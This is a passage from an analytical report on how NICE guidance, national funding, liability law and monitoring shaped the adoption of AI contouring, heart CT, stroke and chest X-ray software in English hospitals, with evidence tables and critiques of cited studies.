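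Prices ranged from £4 to £50 per plan. NICE calculated that if the software replaced the work of a radiographer who costs £65 an hour, the cheapest product would need to save about 4 minutes to pay for itself and the most expensive about 47. The experts' upper estimate was a saving of 30 minutes, worth £32.50 of the radiographer's time, so a £50 product would lose money. It might still pay for itself if it saved a consultant's time. The committee thought that the products would probably save money or break even, but that this depended largely on price and time saved.

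NICE was more optimistic in public. In its news item *Artificial intelligence to speed up contouring in radiotherapy treatment planning*, it estimated that AI could save between 3,750 and 52,500 hours across 75,000 plans. The higher figure implies a saving of 42 minutes per plan, well above what NICE's own experts expected.

### The Exeter group's criticism

Two years later the Exeter group, which had itself worked as an assessor, criticised the process. In *NICE's early value assessment*, Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) explain that assessors typically get nine weeks to review several products at once, and that NICE does not require them to assess the studies' risk of bias.

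Their more serious complaint is that NICE sets no quality standard for the data collected after a recommendation, and a company that collects poor data faces no clear penalty except a greater risk of rejection later. They note that drug companies have often failed to provide the data they agreed to collect. Early approval also moves the financial risk from the company to the NHS. If a product turns out to be poor value, other patients lose the care that the money could have bought, and the hospital is unlikely to recover its setup costs. A recommendation also comes with no funding. NICE had published 21 early value assessments by May 2025, but the only round of research funding had supported seven projects.

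The article contains no formal reply from NICE, though two NICE employees commented on drafts. NICE's power to withdraw guidance is a weak threat for contouring, because hospitals that had bought the products could keep using them. The Exeter group doesn't want to abolish early value assessments and describes many of its proposals as minor.

During the 2023 consultation, a professional body asked whether three years was too long for such a fast-changing technology. NICE answered that it would review the guidance sooner if it had enough evidence. The worry was reasonable, because Mirada, which made DLCExpert, one of the nine products, left the market and several hospitals had to find a replacement.

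### Eight NHS departments

The most promising source of better evidence for NICE was a King's College London study commissioned by NHS England. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) covers 626 patients from eight English radiotherapy departments, using their records. Software had outlined the organs at risk for 399 patients, and staff had done so for the other 227.

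No department adopted AI during the study, so the researchers couldn't run the before-and-after comparison that NICE had suggested. They used manual cases from two departments without AI, along with older manual cases from departments that had it. They took dates from the hospitals' computer systems and compared the median number of days for each step:

| Step | With AI | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining the organs at risk | 0 | 3 |
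| Reviewing the outlines | 3 | 1 |
| Planning the treatment | 1 | 2 |
| Finished plan to first treatment | 6 | 5 |
| Planning scan to first treatment | 17 | 15 |

The software finished its outlines on the day of the scan, but the department did not review them until a session it had booked in advance. Patients therefore started treatment no sooner. The two-day difference in total time was not statistically significant.

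Staff may still have saved a good deal of time that would not show up in a count of days. An oncologist who spends 20 minutes less on each patient has more time for other work, even if no patient starts treatment any sooner. Because the study counted days, it did not measure the number of minutes staff save after checking and correcting the drafts, a figure NICE had called essential.

In the evaluation, oncologists drew 86% of the manual outlines and reviewed all of them. With AI, they did only 38% of the first reviews, while dosimetrists, who specialise in planning radiation doses, did 43%. For departments short of oncologists, this reduction in their share of the reviewing could matter more than the total time taken.

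The first reviewers judged that 16% of the AI outline sets needed no edits, 64% minor edits, 16% moderate edits and 3.5% major edits. No breast case needed more than minor edits, while prostate and head-and-neck cases needed the most editing. The researchers did not ask anyone to score the manual outlines, so the results don't show whether the AI or manual outlines were better. Reviewers also had no way to record that they would rather reject a draft and start again.

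Some departments had a second person review the outlines. These reviewers scored 184 sets and thought that about 13% needed moderate or major edits. If they saw outlines that the first reviewer had already corrected, as the order of the steps suggests, a single check misses some substantial problems and NICE's condition is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

### Use before and after the recommendation

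NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2023) explained that hospital trusts would have to pay for the software, which NICE did not fund. Some public money had already gone into testing. Birmingham Health Partners' *UHB and Cambridge University Hospitals win government funding for ground-breaking AI* describes a national award for contouring technology at the two hospitals.

In May 2024 the UK government promised a larger sum, £15.5 million, in its announcement *AI technology to help cut cancer waiting lists*. Ministers said the software "locates cancer cells", though these products mostly outline healthy organs. The Guardian's *‘Ridiculous’ cuts to AI cancer tech funding in England could cost lives* reports that NHS England cancelled the funding in February 2025. By then the 51 English trusts that provide radiotherapy had been working to install the software, believing the money was secure,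 and some were already using it.

| Date | National action | Use in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| From 2020 | | Departments in the King's evaluation begin installing AI |
| 2022 | NICE selects the topic | |
| July 2023 | Exeter group completes its assessment | Five of the eleven companies report current NHS use |
| August 2023 | NICE consults; the Royal College of Radiologists is still writing its guidance on AI contouring | 36 centres are using AI contouring clinically |
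| September 2023 | NICE recommends nine products | |
| May 2024 | Government promises £15.5 million | |
| October–December 2024 | | 63% of cancer centres use AI, mostly for contouring |
| February 2025 | NHS England cancels the funding | Some trusts have already started using the software |
| 2025 | | 81% of cancer centres use AI contouring |

The figure of 36 centres comes from a survey that a professional organisation cited in its consultation response. There are 51 English trusts and perhaps ten centres in the other three nations, about 61 in total, so 36 would be 59%. The census more than a year later found a similar share, 63%. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, since the earlier one could include private clinics or several sites run by one trust. Still, the number of centres using AI seems to have barely grown in the first year after NICE's recommendation.

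In a March 2025 briefing, the Royal College of Radiologists wrote that the 63% had deployed AI tools "within the past year". They can't all have been new users who started after the guidance if 36 centres were already using AI contouring in August 2023, because only about 25 centres, or 41% of the total, would have been left to start. Many of the 63% must have been replacing or adding to tools they already had.

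By 2025, about 49 of the 61 centres used AI contouring. So the guidance could have led at most about 13 centres to start, about a fifth of the total, unless others started earlier because they expected NICE's approval. It may also have led existing users to apply the software to more patients, but the census doesn't measure that.

The timing of the 2025 rise fits the promise of money better than it fits the guidance, because trusts were preparing to install the software in late 2024. The effects of the two are hard to separate, since the government may have found it easier to promise £15.5 million for products that NICE had recommended. Use kept rising after the cancellation, so hospitals evidently found other ways to pay. The college still wanted a national programme. Some centres had seen no benefit from the software, which the college thought might be due to cheap tools, lack of training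 and poor connections to existing IT systems.

### German-speaking countries and the United States

Germany, Austria and Switzerland had no equivalent of the NICE recommendation. Vorbach and colleagues surveyed members of the German and Austrian radiotherapy societies between June and August 2024, and 107 of the 163 people who completed the survey (66%) said that AI contouring was in routine clinical use. Nearly two-thirds of these users had worked with it for more than a year, so they had started before NICE published its guidance. All but seven of the 107 used software from a company on NICE's list, so these specialists were using much the same products without NICE's help.

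The 66% is a share of respondents, not departments, so it can't be compared directly with the 63% of British centres a few months later. Several respondents could have worked in the same department, and half worked in university hospitals. Only 12% of those invited took part, so users may be overrepresented. Only nine of the 25 respondents from non-university hospitals reported using AI contouring. German-speaking departments as a whole could therefore have been some way behind British ones.

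The survey shows that AI contouring can become routine for many specialists without a recommendation like NICE's. It doesn't show that British centres would have adopted it as widely without one, because they may have had less money or more cautious managers. The German-speaking countries also had some guidance. European and American professional societies published a joint guideline on AI in radiotherapy in 2024, although 60% of the respondents still wanted one on contouring from their own society.

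The American evidence is more limited. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, received 80 survey responses between July and November 2025 through a medical physics mailing list and QR codes at a conference. Of the respondents, 85% used AI, but Sohn and colleagues warn that people keen on AI were probably more likely to answer, and that the figure describes only their sample. It therefore can't show whether AI use is more common in the United States than in Britain.

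Of the 68 American respondents who used AI, 60 had contouring software and only 16 used AI for treatment planning. British cancer centres also favour contouring. NICE's recommendation can't explain the American preference. The nature of the work probably explains the preference in both countries, since contouring is slow and repetitive, most radiotherapy patients need it, and a trained person can see many of the software's mistakes on the screen.

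## Heart, stroke and chest imaging: when guidance and funding diverge

For radiotherapy contouring, NICE's recommendation and the government's promise of funding came within eight months of each other, so it is hard to tell which of them hospitals responded to. The effects of guidance and funding are easier to separate for three other kinds of imaging software. NICE endorsed a heart tool about a year before NHS England began paying for it. Nearly every English stroke unit had AI before NICE judged it fit to use. NHS England had already launched a programme to fund chest X-ray software when NICE advised hospitals to use it only for research.

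### Heart CT: recommended in 2017, centrally funded from 2018

A CT scan of the heart can show that a coronary artery has narrowed, but not whether the narrowing reduces blood flow enough to cause chest pain. A cardiologist can find out by threading a pressure wire into the artery and measuring the fractional flow reserve, the maximum blood flow through the narrowed artery divided by the maximum flow through a normal one. Doctors may consider a stent or bypass if the result is 0.80 or below.

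The American company HeartFlow estimates the same ratio from a CT scan that the patient has already had. The hospital sends the scan to the company, which uses deep learning to trace the arteries and then simulates blood flow through a 3D model of them. According to NICE's *HeartFlow FFRCT for estimating fractional flow reserve from coronary CT angiography* (2017), a company analyst prepares the model and the hospital gets a report within 48 hours.

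NICE published its guidance on HeartFlow on 13 February 2017 and concluded that the evidence supported adoption. It recommended that doctors consider HeartFlow for patients with stable, recent chest pain who were being offered a heart CT. In the main accuracy study, of 254 patients, HeartFlow had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. Six studies of CT alone found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 68%, so HeartFlow's advantage was that it would spare more patients an invasive test they didn't need. It cost £700 per patient, but NICE expected the savings from avoided procedures to exceed this, and in 2021 estimated a net saving of £391 per patient.

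In NICE's case study of the product, an interviewee says that NICE and the UK were the first in the world to embrace it. But Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues (2025) report in *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* that by March 2018, 13 months after the recommendation, the NHS had not commissioned it at any site. They blame the price, tight hospital budgets and the "black box" element of an analysis done outside the hospital.

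NHS England then began paying for the tests through a national innovation programme, so trusts paid nothing per test. Within 12 months, 27 hospitals were using HeartFlow, but after three years only 54 of England's 124 acute trusts (44%) were using it. The median time from funding to first use was 4.7 months, but many centres took up to 36 months to set up the IT and get information governance approval.

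In 2021 NHS England moved HeartFlow to the MedTech Funding Mandate, a programme under which trusts and local health boards pay for the test. *Futuristic 3D heart scans on NHS speed up diagnosis and save millions*, Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital's announcement of the results of the study by Fairbairn and colleagues, reports that 56 hospitals offered the test. If this count is comparable with the earlier one, HeartFlow had barely spread since central funding ended, although NICE still recommended it.

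Fairbairn and colleagues followed 90,553 patients who had a heart CT at the first 27 hospitals between April 2017 and December 2020. They compared patients scanned before their hospital had HeartFlow with those scanned afterwards. Doctors sent only about one in seven of the later scans to the company, but the study included all the patients, which avoided the bias from comparing those the doctors selected with the rest.

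| Within two years of the scan | Before HeartFlow | After HeartFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Heart attack | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Invasive angiogram | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Invasive angiogram that led to no treatment | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Procedure to open or bypass an artery | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Non-invasive heart tests per 1,000 patients | 189 | 167 |

The difference in deaths disappeared after adjustment for age and other illnesses. After the same adjustment, the risk of a heart attack was 18% higher in the later group (margin of error 5% to 34%). A second analysis, which matched similar patients in the two groups, found no significant difference. The later group also lived through more of the pandemic, when heart attacks became more common. Fairbairn and colleagues, who include HeartFlow staff, call the technology safe but want longer-term study of heart attacks. Their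 safety claim seems fair for deaths but a little generous for heart attacks.

The researchers did not work out whether the NHS saved money, but a rough calculation suggests it may not have. At £700 each, analysing one scan in seven costs about £100,000 per 1,000 patients. Those patients had about 11 fewer angiograms and 22 fewer other tests, so each avoided test would have to cost around £3,000 for the software to pay for itself. Angiograms were already becoming less common nationally, so HeartFlow may not have caused the whole fall. NICE had also hoped for fewer procedures to open or bypass arteries, but there were slightly more. The price may have changed, but hospitals that declined to pay £700 a patient may have had a sound financial reason, rather than being unaware of the guidance.

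### Stroke: adopted before NICE's verdict

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, a specialist can sometimes remove it with instruments passed through the blood vessels, a procedure called thrombectomy. Patients should have it as soon as possible, and few can benefit after 24 hours. But nearly three-quarters of stroke patients in England first go to their nearest stroke hospital, which usually can't perform thrombectomy and often has no specialist in brain imaging. Stroke software analyses a patient's CT scan for bleeding, damaged tissue and blocked arteries, and lets specialists at the thrombectomy centre see the images quickly.

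In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues found that five of the 107 English hospitals that admit acute stroke patients used AI imaging support at the end of February 2020, and 82 did three years later. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024), the number was 99, and the remaining units planned to start before the end of 2023.

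On 23 January 2024, NICE allowed hospitals to use two products, e-Stroke and RapidAI, while researchers gathered more evidence. In May it added a third, Viz, which by then had a high enough class of CE mark. It restricted ten others to research. As with contouring, hospitals could use the approved products only if a professional reviewed the output and the products had DTAC approval.

The evidence was limited even for the approved products. NICE's assessors found no acceptable study of how accurately doctors read scans with the software's help. Most of the before-and-after studies suggested faster treatment, but they had a high risk of bias, and hospitals were changing their stroke care in other ways at the time. In one study, the software failed to process 20 of 176 scans. However, licences for the three products cost roughly £15,000 to £30,000 per hospital per year, and NICE calculated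 that a small increase in thrombectomies would probably make them good value.

In its reasons, NICE also mentioned that the NHS already used the software widely. It didn't say how much this influenced the decision, but restricting the products to research would have disrupted care at 99 hospitals. In this case, adoption may have influenced the guidance more than the other way round.

Before then, stroke AI had spread without a NICE verdict on the software, but other national bodies had encouraged hospitals to use it. NHS England funded an evaluation at 26 hospitals of a product made by the Oxford company Brainomix. UK stroke guidelines supported this kind of software, and an NHS improvement programme, Getting It Right First Time, recommended making it more widely available. NICE had also recommended thrombectomy for some patients 6 to 24 hours after a stroke, based on trials that used RapidAI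 to select suitable patients. Experts told the NICE committee that they disagreed about whether hospitals needed the software to select patients.

Nagaratnam and colleagues evaluated the Brainomix software at those 26 hospitals and compared them with the other 81. They measured the share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy in two 14-month periods, the first ending in February 2020 and the second in February 2023:

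| Hospitals | Thrombectomy rate before | Thrombectomy rate after | Hospitals using AI before | Hospitals using AI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | 6% | 69% |

NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports as its main finding that the rate doubled at the evaluation hospitals. If the rate there had grown in the same proportion as elsewhere, it would have reached about 3.7%, leaving 0.9 percentage points that the software might explain. The true effect could be larger, because most of the comparison hospitals had also adopted AI by the end, or smaller, if the evaluation hospitals were improving faster for other reasons.

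After the evaluation hospitals installed the software, doctors used it for only 54% of patients, although counting by hospital would give 100% adoption. Among patients whose scans doctors reviewed with AI, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the others. The gap remained after adjustment for stroke severity and other differences, but doctors may have used the software when they already suspected a large clot.

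According to NHS England, AI use was also associated with a 64-minute reduction in the time between a patient's arrival at a hospital without thrombectomy and departure for one that offered it, which matters a great deal in stroke care. It is unclear whether the AI's analysis saved this time, because the software also sends the images to the specialist. Several stakeholders had told NICE that the NHS's own imaging system couldn't share images as quickly, or would need expensive upgrades to do so. Some hospitals may have bought stroke AI partly to share images.

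NHS England also reports that patients whose scans were reviewed with AI were more likely to leave hospital in good condition, with no increase in hospital deaths. Data on their condition six months later were too incomplete to use. Four of the researchers worked for Brainomix, though an outside body and independent clinicians carried out the analysis. The analysis appeared in 2025, after NHS England had finished rolling out AI to every stroke centre in summer 2024.

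### Chest X-rays: national money for software restricted to research

The government announced £21 million for AI diagnostics in June 2023, and the resulting AI Diagnostic Fund started in July. It supported 12 imaging networks (groups of hospitals that cooperate on scanning) and 66 of the 124 acute trusts in England. It aimed to speed up diagnosis, cut backlogs and relieve overstretched staff.

Two months later, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) found no good evidence that the software would do any of this for patients referred by their GP. NICE published it on 28 September, the day after it recommended contouring software. The committee considered 14 products and found no evidence for ten of them. Only two studies had measured how well AI detected lung cancer itself, and both tested Red dot, which has since left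 the UK market. None of the studies suggested that radiologists read X-rays faster with AI.

Much of the research involved hospital patients or people whose referral route was unclear, but GPs mostly order chest X-rays to rule out cancer in people who are unlikely to have it. Hospital patients are more likely to have the disease, often at a later stage, when it is easier to see. Software that performs well on them may miss the small, early tumours that a GP most wants to find. False alarms would send healthy people for CT scans and lengthen the queue for others. The committee also worried that a radiologist who had seen an AI all-clear might look less carefully.

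NICE advised the NHS not to use the software to inform clinical decisions until there was more evidence, and not to pay for it from core budgets.

The conflict with the £21 million programme was therefore less direct than it looks. The money was ring-fenced, and NICE says that evaluations at the funded trusts aim to fill the gaps in its evidence. The programme also covered uses that NICE had not assessed, such as finding fractures and checking the position of feeding tubes, and one network chose software for CT scans instead of X-rays. But NHS England was paying to put tools into live clinical services, with the stated aim of shortening waits, before anyone had shown that they did so. A radiologist at a funded trust could reasonably have taken the programme as official approval.

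### Delays in the chest programme

Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied the programme between March and September 2024. They covered 10 of the 12 networks and studied three in depth, including two trusts in each. They interviewed 51 network leaders, hospital staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. Public research money funded the work, although one of the researchers also sat on an NHS England committee overseeing AI deployment funding.

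Two networks declined to take part because they lacked the capacity. One had joined late, and the other was having severe difficulty introducing its software, so the study may understate the programme's problems. Even among those that took part, progress was much slower than NHS England had planned:

| Network | Contract signed | AI in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan for all networks | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
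| First in-depth network | March 2024 | September–December 2024 |
| Second in-depth network | May 2024 | July–December 2024 |
| Third in-depth network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

Across the whole programme, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025, so a third still had nothing in use 18 months after the planned start.

Choosing a product took up some of that time. Companies had to join a national purchasing framework, which checked their compliance with device regulation, data protection and cybersecurity requirements. Each network then received between four and nine bids. Some members of the selection panels doubted whether they could tell the products apart, and complained of too many documents and too much technical detail. The bids often took little account of local IT systems, and panel members thought a demonstration on their own system would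 have helped.

Sixteen companies bid to the networks in the study, and two won contracts. Every network had to deal with queries from unsuccessful companies, some of which alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so some appointed a lead trust to sign for the group, while in others each trust signed separately. These arrangements added several weeks.

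Installing the software took longer still. It has to exchange data with the systems that store images and manage radiologists' work, and these varied between trusts, so staff often had to repeat the technical work at each one. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to move its trusts onto a common image archive, which may help with future AI tools but delayed this one.

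Each trust also ran its own approval process, despite the national checks on suppliers. Many would not or could not accept forms written to another trust's template, and some approval committees met infrequently. Approval was faster at one trust because the clinical safety officer joined a long project meeting and assessed the hazard documents there.

These reviews could raise useful questions. During its hazard assessment, one trust asked how to ensure that only trained staff used the tool, since the imaging system couldn't restrict access for individual users. It decided to keep a training log, but recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where staff change more often.

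Staff were short of time throughout, especially in winter. Senior clinicians worried about who would be accountable if the AI missed something, and the training did not address this. NHS England wanted data on each service before and after installation, and withheld funding until it had the pre-installation data. Seven of the ten networks found the data hard to provide quickly, because trusts often had to link records from separate systems.

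Trusts made better progress when they had a dedicated project manager. Without one, clinical staff organised meetings and chased approvals on top of their usual work. Clinicians who understood AI and knew the local committees also helped, as did committed supplier staff. The national team provided template specifications and held weekly meetings, where networks shared documents and warned each other about problems. Much of this support amounted to guidance, and Ramsay and colleagues report that the lack of established guidance on buying and installing AI had added to the uncertainty. Their study is therefore some of the best evidence that guidance helps, provided it offers practical advice on getting a tool working rather than a judgement on whether to have one.

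Because of the delays, Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues could not study what happened once radiologists began using the tools, so they have no results on missed cancers, reporting times or costs. Their full report, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2026), similarly recommends more time, dedicated staff and simpler approval processes.

The government has expanded the programme anyway, committing another £20 million in June 2026 to put chest X-ray AI in every English trust by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology "proven" and cites early data showing that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". An average for all scans would be lower than the figure for the most complex ones even if AI had made no difference.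 Faster reporting also would not answer NICE's question about whether radiologists using AI detect more cancers or miss more.

### Verdict, money and uptake compared

| Tool | NICE's verdict | National money | Uptake in England unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | Adoption supported, February 2017 | Central funding from 2018; local bodies pay from 2021 | No sites in March 2018; 54 of 124 acute trusts after three years; later 56 hospitals |
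| Stroke CT | Three products usable while evidence is gathered, January and May 2024 | NHS England award for an evaluation at 26 hospitals | 82 of 107 hospitals by February 2023; 99 before the verdict |
| Chest X-ray | Research only, September 2023 | £21 million from 2023; £20 million more announced in 2026 | 43 of the 66 funded trusts by June 2025 |
| Radiotherapy contouring | Nine products usable for three years, September 2023 | £15.5 million promised in May 2024, cancelled in February 2025 | 36 UK centres before the verdict; 81% of UK cancer centres in 2025 |

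NICE's favourable verdict on heart CT software seems to have done little by itself to increase adoption. Hospitals didn't adopt the software until NHS England paid for it, and uptake nearly stopped once hospitals had to pay again. Contouring and stroke software reached most hospitals before NICE approved them, and neither needed a national programme to pay for every site. Both were much cheaper than heart CT software. Contouring cost £4 to £50 per plan, and stroke software had a fixed annual fee. Central funding may matter mainly for products that a department can't afford from its own budget.

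Central funding was enough to get chest X-ray software into dozens of trusts despite NICE's caution, but the rollout was slow. HeartFlow's heart CT software had both NICE's support and central funding between 2018 and 2021, and reached 27 hospitals in its first year. The chest X-ray programme had funding without NICE's support, and reached 24 trusts in about 16 months. NICE's support may explain some of the difference, but HeartFlow was also a single product from one company, so hospitals did not have to compare rival bids or deal with complaints from losing bidders.

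The four tools differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. Stroke doctors urgently needed to share images, while a radiologist can report a chest X-ray without AI. The pandemic disrupted the heart programme in its last year. Guidance can also attract funding, as it may have done for contouring. These tools are well documented largely because national bodies took an interest in them. A product that NICE recommended but hospitals ignored, or one that spread without official attention, would be less likely to have a published evaluation.

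The 58 acute trusts outside the original chest programme could provide a better test. They had the same NICE guidance, device law and safety standards as the 66 funded trusts, but no money from the fund. If few of them had bought chest X-ray AI by 2025, funding was probably the main reason the other trusts adopted it. The government said in June 2026 that half of England's trusts had the technology, roughly the share it had funded. That would suggest very little adoption elsewhere, unless the government counted only trusts in its own programme.

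## Liability and monitoring: what the rules leave to clinicians and hospitals

Senior clinicians in the chest X-ray programme worried about who would be accountable if the AI missed something. The Royal College of Radiologists' position paper of January 2026 says that its members use AI widely and mostly support it, but have limited trust in its accuracy and regularly cite liability as a major concern. The college gives percentages for use and support but not for these worries, so it is hard to know how common they are.

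If national guidance and standards encouraged adoption by making doctors feel protected, specialists should be able to find out who is liable for an error and whether a tool still works as well as it did when the hospital bought it. English law is now fairly clear about who is liable for most errors, but hospitals have much less help with checking that their tools still work as well.

### Who answers when AI contributes to an error

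On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on harm involving AI. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce and Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm. Its main conclusion is that courts can resolve most disputes about AI without new legislation. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026).

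Suppose a program for finding lung nodules misses a tumour, the radiologist reports the scan as clear, and the patient sues. The court would apply the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, and ask whether a responsible body of radiologists would have acted the same way. Under a later case, Bolitho, the opinion of those radiologists must also be logically defensible. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* explains that the same tests apply whether a doctor followed the AI or declined to use it.

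A court would hear expert evidence and take account of any regulatory guidelines, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's analysis, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Guidance can therefore give doctors some of the legal protection its supporters claim, but it can also count against them. If an oncologist approved an AI contour without looking at it, the patient's lawyers could point out that NICE requires a professional to review every contour. A doctor who doesn't understand a tool, or doesn't check what it produces, will also struggle to show reasonable care.

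Nobody can sue the software, because it has no legal personality. For the same reason, a hospital isn't liable for its software's mistakes in the way it is for its employees' negligence, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. But an NHS trust also owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, so it can't hand responsibility for their care to anyone else. The patient would therefore normally sue the trust, and the radiologist would not normally pay the damages. The employer or the GMC could still investigate the radiologist, which may be what many doctors fear.

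A trust that has paid damages can try to recover money from the developer. It might rely on an indemnity in its contract or, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes, on the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which allows a party liable for harm to recover a share of the damages from another party liable for the same harm.

Clinicians who avoid AI could still face negligence claims. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who fails to use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. According to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, a professional could be liable if a competent colleague would have used the AI. The patient would also have to prove that using it would probably have prevented the harm. That could be difficult if the manufacturer has since updated the program and nobody can reproduce the old version's output.

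The law is least settled when the software was wrong but the radiologist relied on it reasonably. Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that there was no negligence and the claim therefore fails. But it also thinks a trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. Both could be true if the developer had been careless and the trust had to answer for that. If nobody was careless, the patient may have no negligence claim.

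Product liability law may only partly fill this gap. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person injured by a defective product can claim without proving negligence, but the Act may not cover software sold on its own. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, calls this a gap in the law, according to Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck*. A patient's rights could depend on how the manufacturer delivered the software, because AI built into a scanner might count as part of a product, while a chatbot or a program on the hospital's server might not.

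| What went wrong | Who would probably answer | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist accepted a result that a careful colleague would have questioned | The trust, as employer | How much checking each kind of tool needs |
| The trust chose an unsuitable tool or did not train its staff | The trust, which may seek a contribution from the developer | How much testing a trust should do before use |
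| The radiologist did not use an effective tool | The trust, if a competent colleague would have used it | When a tool becomes good enough that doctors must use it |
| The tool was wrong although the radiologist and trust took reasonable care | Perhaps the manufacturer, perhaps nobody | Whether standalone software is a product |

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to the government, described the 1987 regime as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI, in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). In October 2026 it published a consultation paper, *Product liability*, and is taking responses until 14 January 2027. One proposal would restart the final deadline for claims whenever a producer substantially modifies a product, which would help patients harmed by an update to an old program. The European Union has already updated its rules.

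### Why a tool can become less accurate after installation

A program can start to perform worse even if nobody changes it. The Royal College of Radiologists gives three common reasons for changes in performance: the hospital's patients change, the hospital replaces its imaging equipment, or the manufacturer updates the software. For example, a new X-ray machine might produce images with a different contrast from those used to train the program.

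It is easy to underestimate how much a change in patients can affect a program's reliability. In an invented example, a program flags 90% of the chest X-rays that show cancer and 10% of the rest. If 200 of 10,000 patients have cancer, it flags 180 of them and 980 people without cancer, so about one flag in six is correct. Local GPs then start referring people at lower risk, and only 100 of the next 10,000 have cancer. The program flags 90 of them and 990 people without cancer, so one flag in twelve is correct. The software is the same, but radiologists who see about twice as many false alarms for each cancer it detects may start to ignore it.

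Both the manufacturer and the hospital could notice such changes. The law requires the manufacturer of a medical device to carry out post-market surveillance, which means collecting and acting on information about the product's safety and performance once it is on sale. The hospital does its own post-deployment monitoring to check that the tool works for its patients and on its scanners. The college says manufacturers have extensive guidance on surveillance, but radiology and oncology departments have no comparable help. Each new tool also needs its own monitoring arrangements, which take up clinicians' time even though saving time may have been the reason for buying it.

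Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can easily do the other's monitoring. The manufacturer can compare many hospitals, but it may never learn which patients turned out to have cancer. The hospital has those records but often has too few cases to detect a change. Suppose an update reduces the share of cancers a program detects from 90% to 85%. A hospital with 40 cancers a year would expect six misses instead of four, which could easily be chance. Twenty such hospitals together would expect 120 misses instead of 80, which is much less likely to be chance. But if only one of the twenty had a problem, because it had changed its scanner, the problem would not be visible in the combined figures.

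This is a good argument for the college's main proposal, a single national monitoring system for AI medical devices. The system would give clinicians a simple way to report errors, collect performance data from hospitals where needed, and quickly alert departments to local and national problems. Doctors who think companies are "marking their own homework" might also trust it more. The college concedes that the system would be hard to build and would need trials at varied sites.

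Existing reporting depends largely on somebody noticing an incident. Staff and patients can already report problems with AI devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but the MHRA found that some healthcare professionals didn't know this. In England, DCB0160 requires hospitals to update a safety case after a software change or an incident that reveals a new risk, but a slow decline in an AI tool's performance may involve neither.

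The UK government's June 2026 report on the national commission's evidence describes a round table at which eight organisations, mostly healthcare AI companies, discussed building monitoring into their products. They proposed recording both the AI's suggestions and how often clinicians accept them. This could help show whether doctors have stopped questioning a tool, which would make it more dangerous.

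### What the national commission heard

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence. HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on surveillance after sale. Respondents chose to reply, so we can't infer from the 73% what share of clinicians or the public would agree.

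The agreement between groups with different interests is more informative. According to the MHRA, at least 58% of respondents in each group (patients, professionals, healthcare providers and industry) thought the safety and performance rules were insufficient, and at least 61% in each group thought the same of post-market surveillance. Only 23% of industry respondents defended the surveillance system, even though it lets companies do much of their own monitoring.

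They disagreed more about liability:

| Respondents | Existing law is unfit for AI | Existing law works in most cases but has gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | 75% | not reported |
| Healthcare professionals | 50% | 36% |
| Healthcare providers | 49% | 33% |
| Industry | not reported | 62% |

All of them answered before the taskforce published its legal statement, which might have reassured some of the professionals but would not have answered every complaint. At the companies' round table, participants feared that clinicians would become "liability sinks", blamed for errors that the software's design had made likely. At another round table, lawyers, regulators, medical defence organisations and others observed that calling a product a "decision support tool" helps to keep responsibility with the doctor. These objections concern who ought to bear the risk, which a clear statement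 of the present law doesn't settle.

Professional bodies also described practical difficulties to the commission, which heard from 117 people at 31 organisations. They said that hospitals struggled to record near misses, track performance over time and find staff for this work. A rule that makes the clinician the final check depends on clinicians being willing to disagree with the software, but those consulted thought that inexperienced staff might not feel able to.

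### What the public asked for

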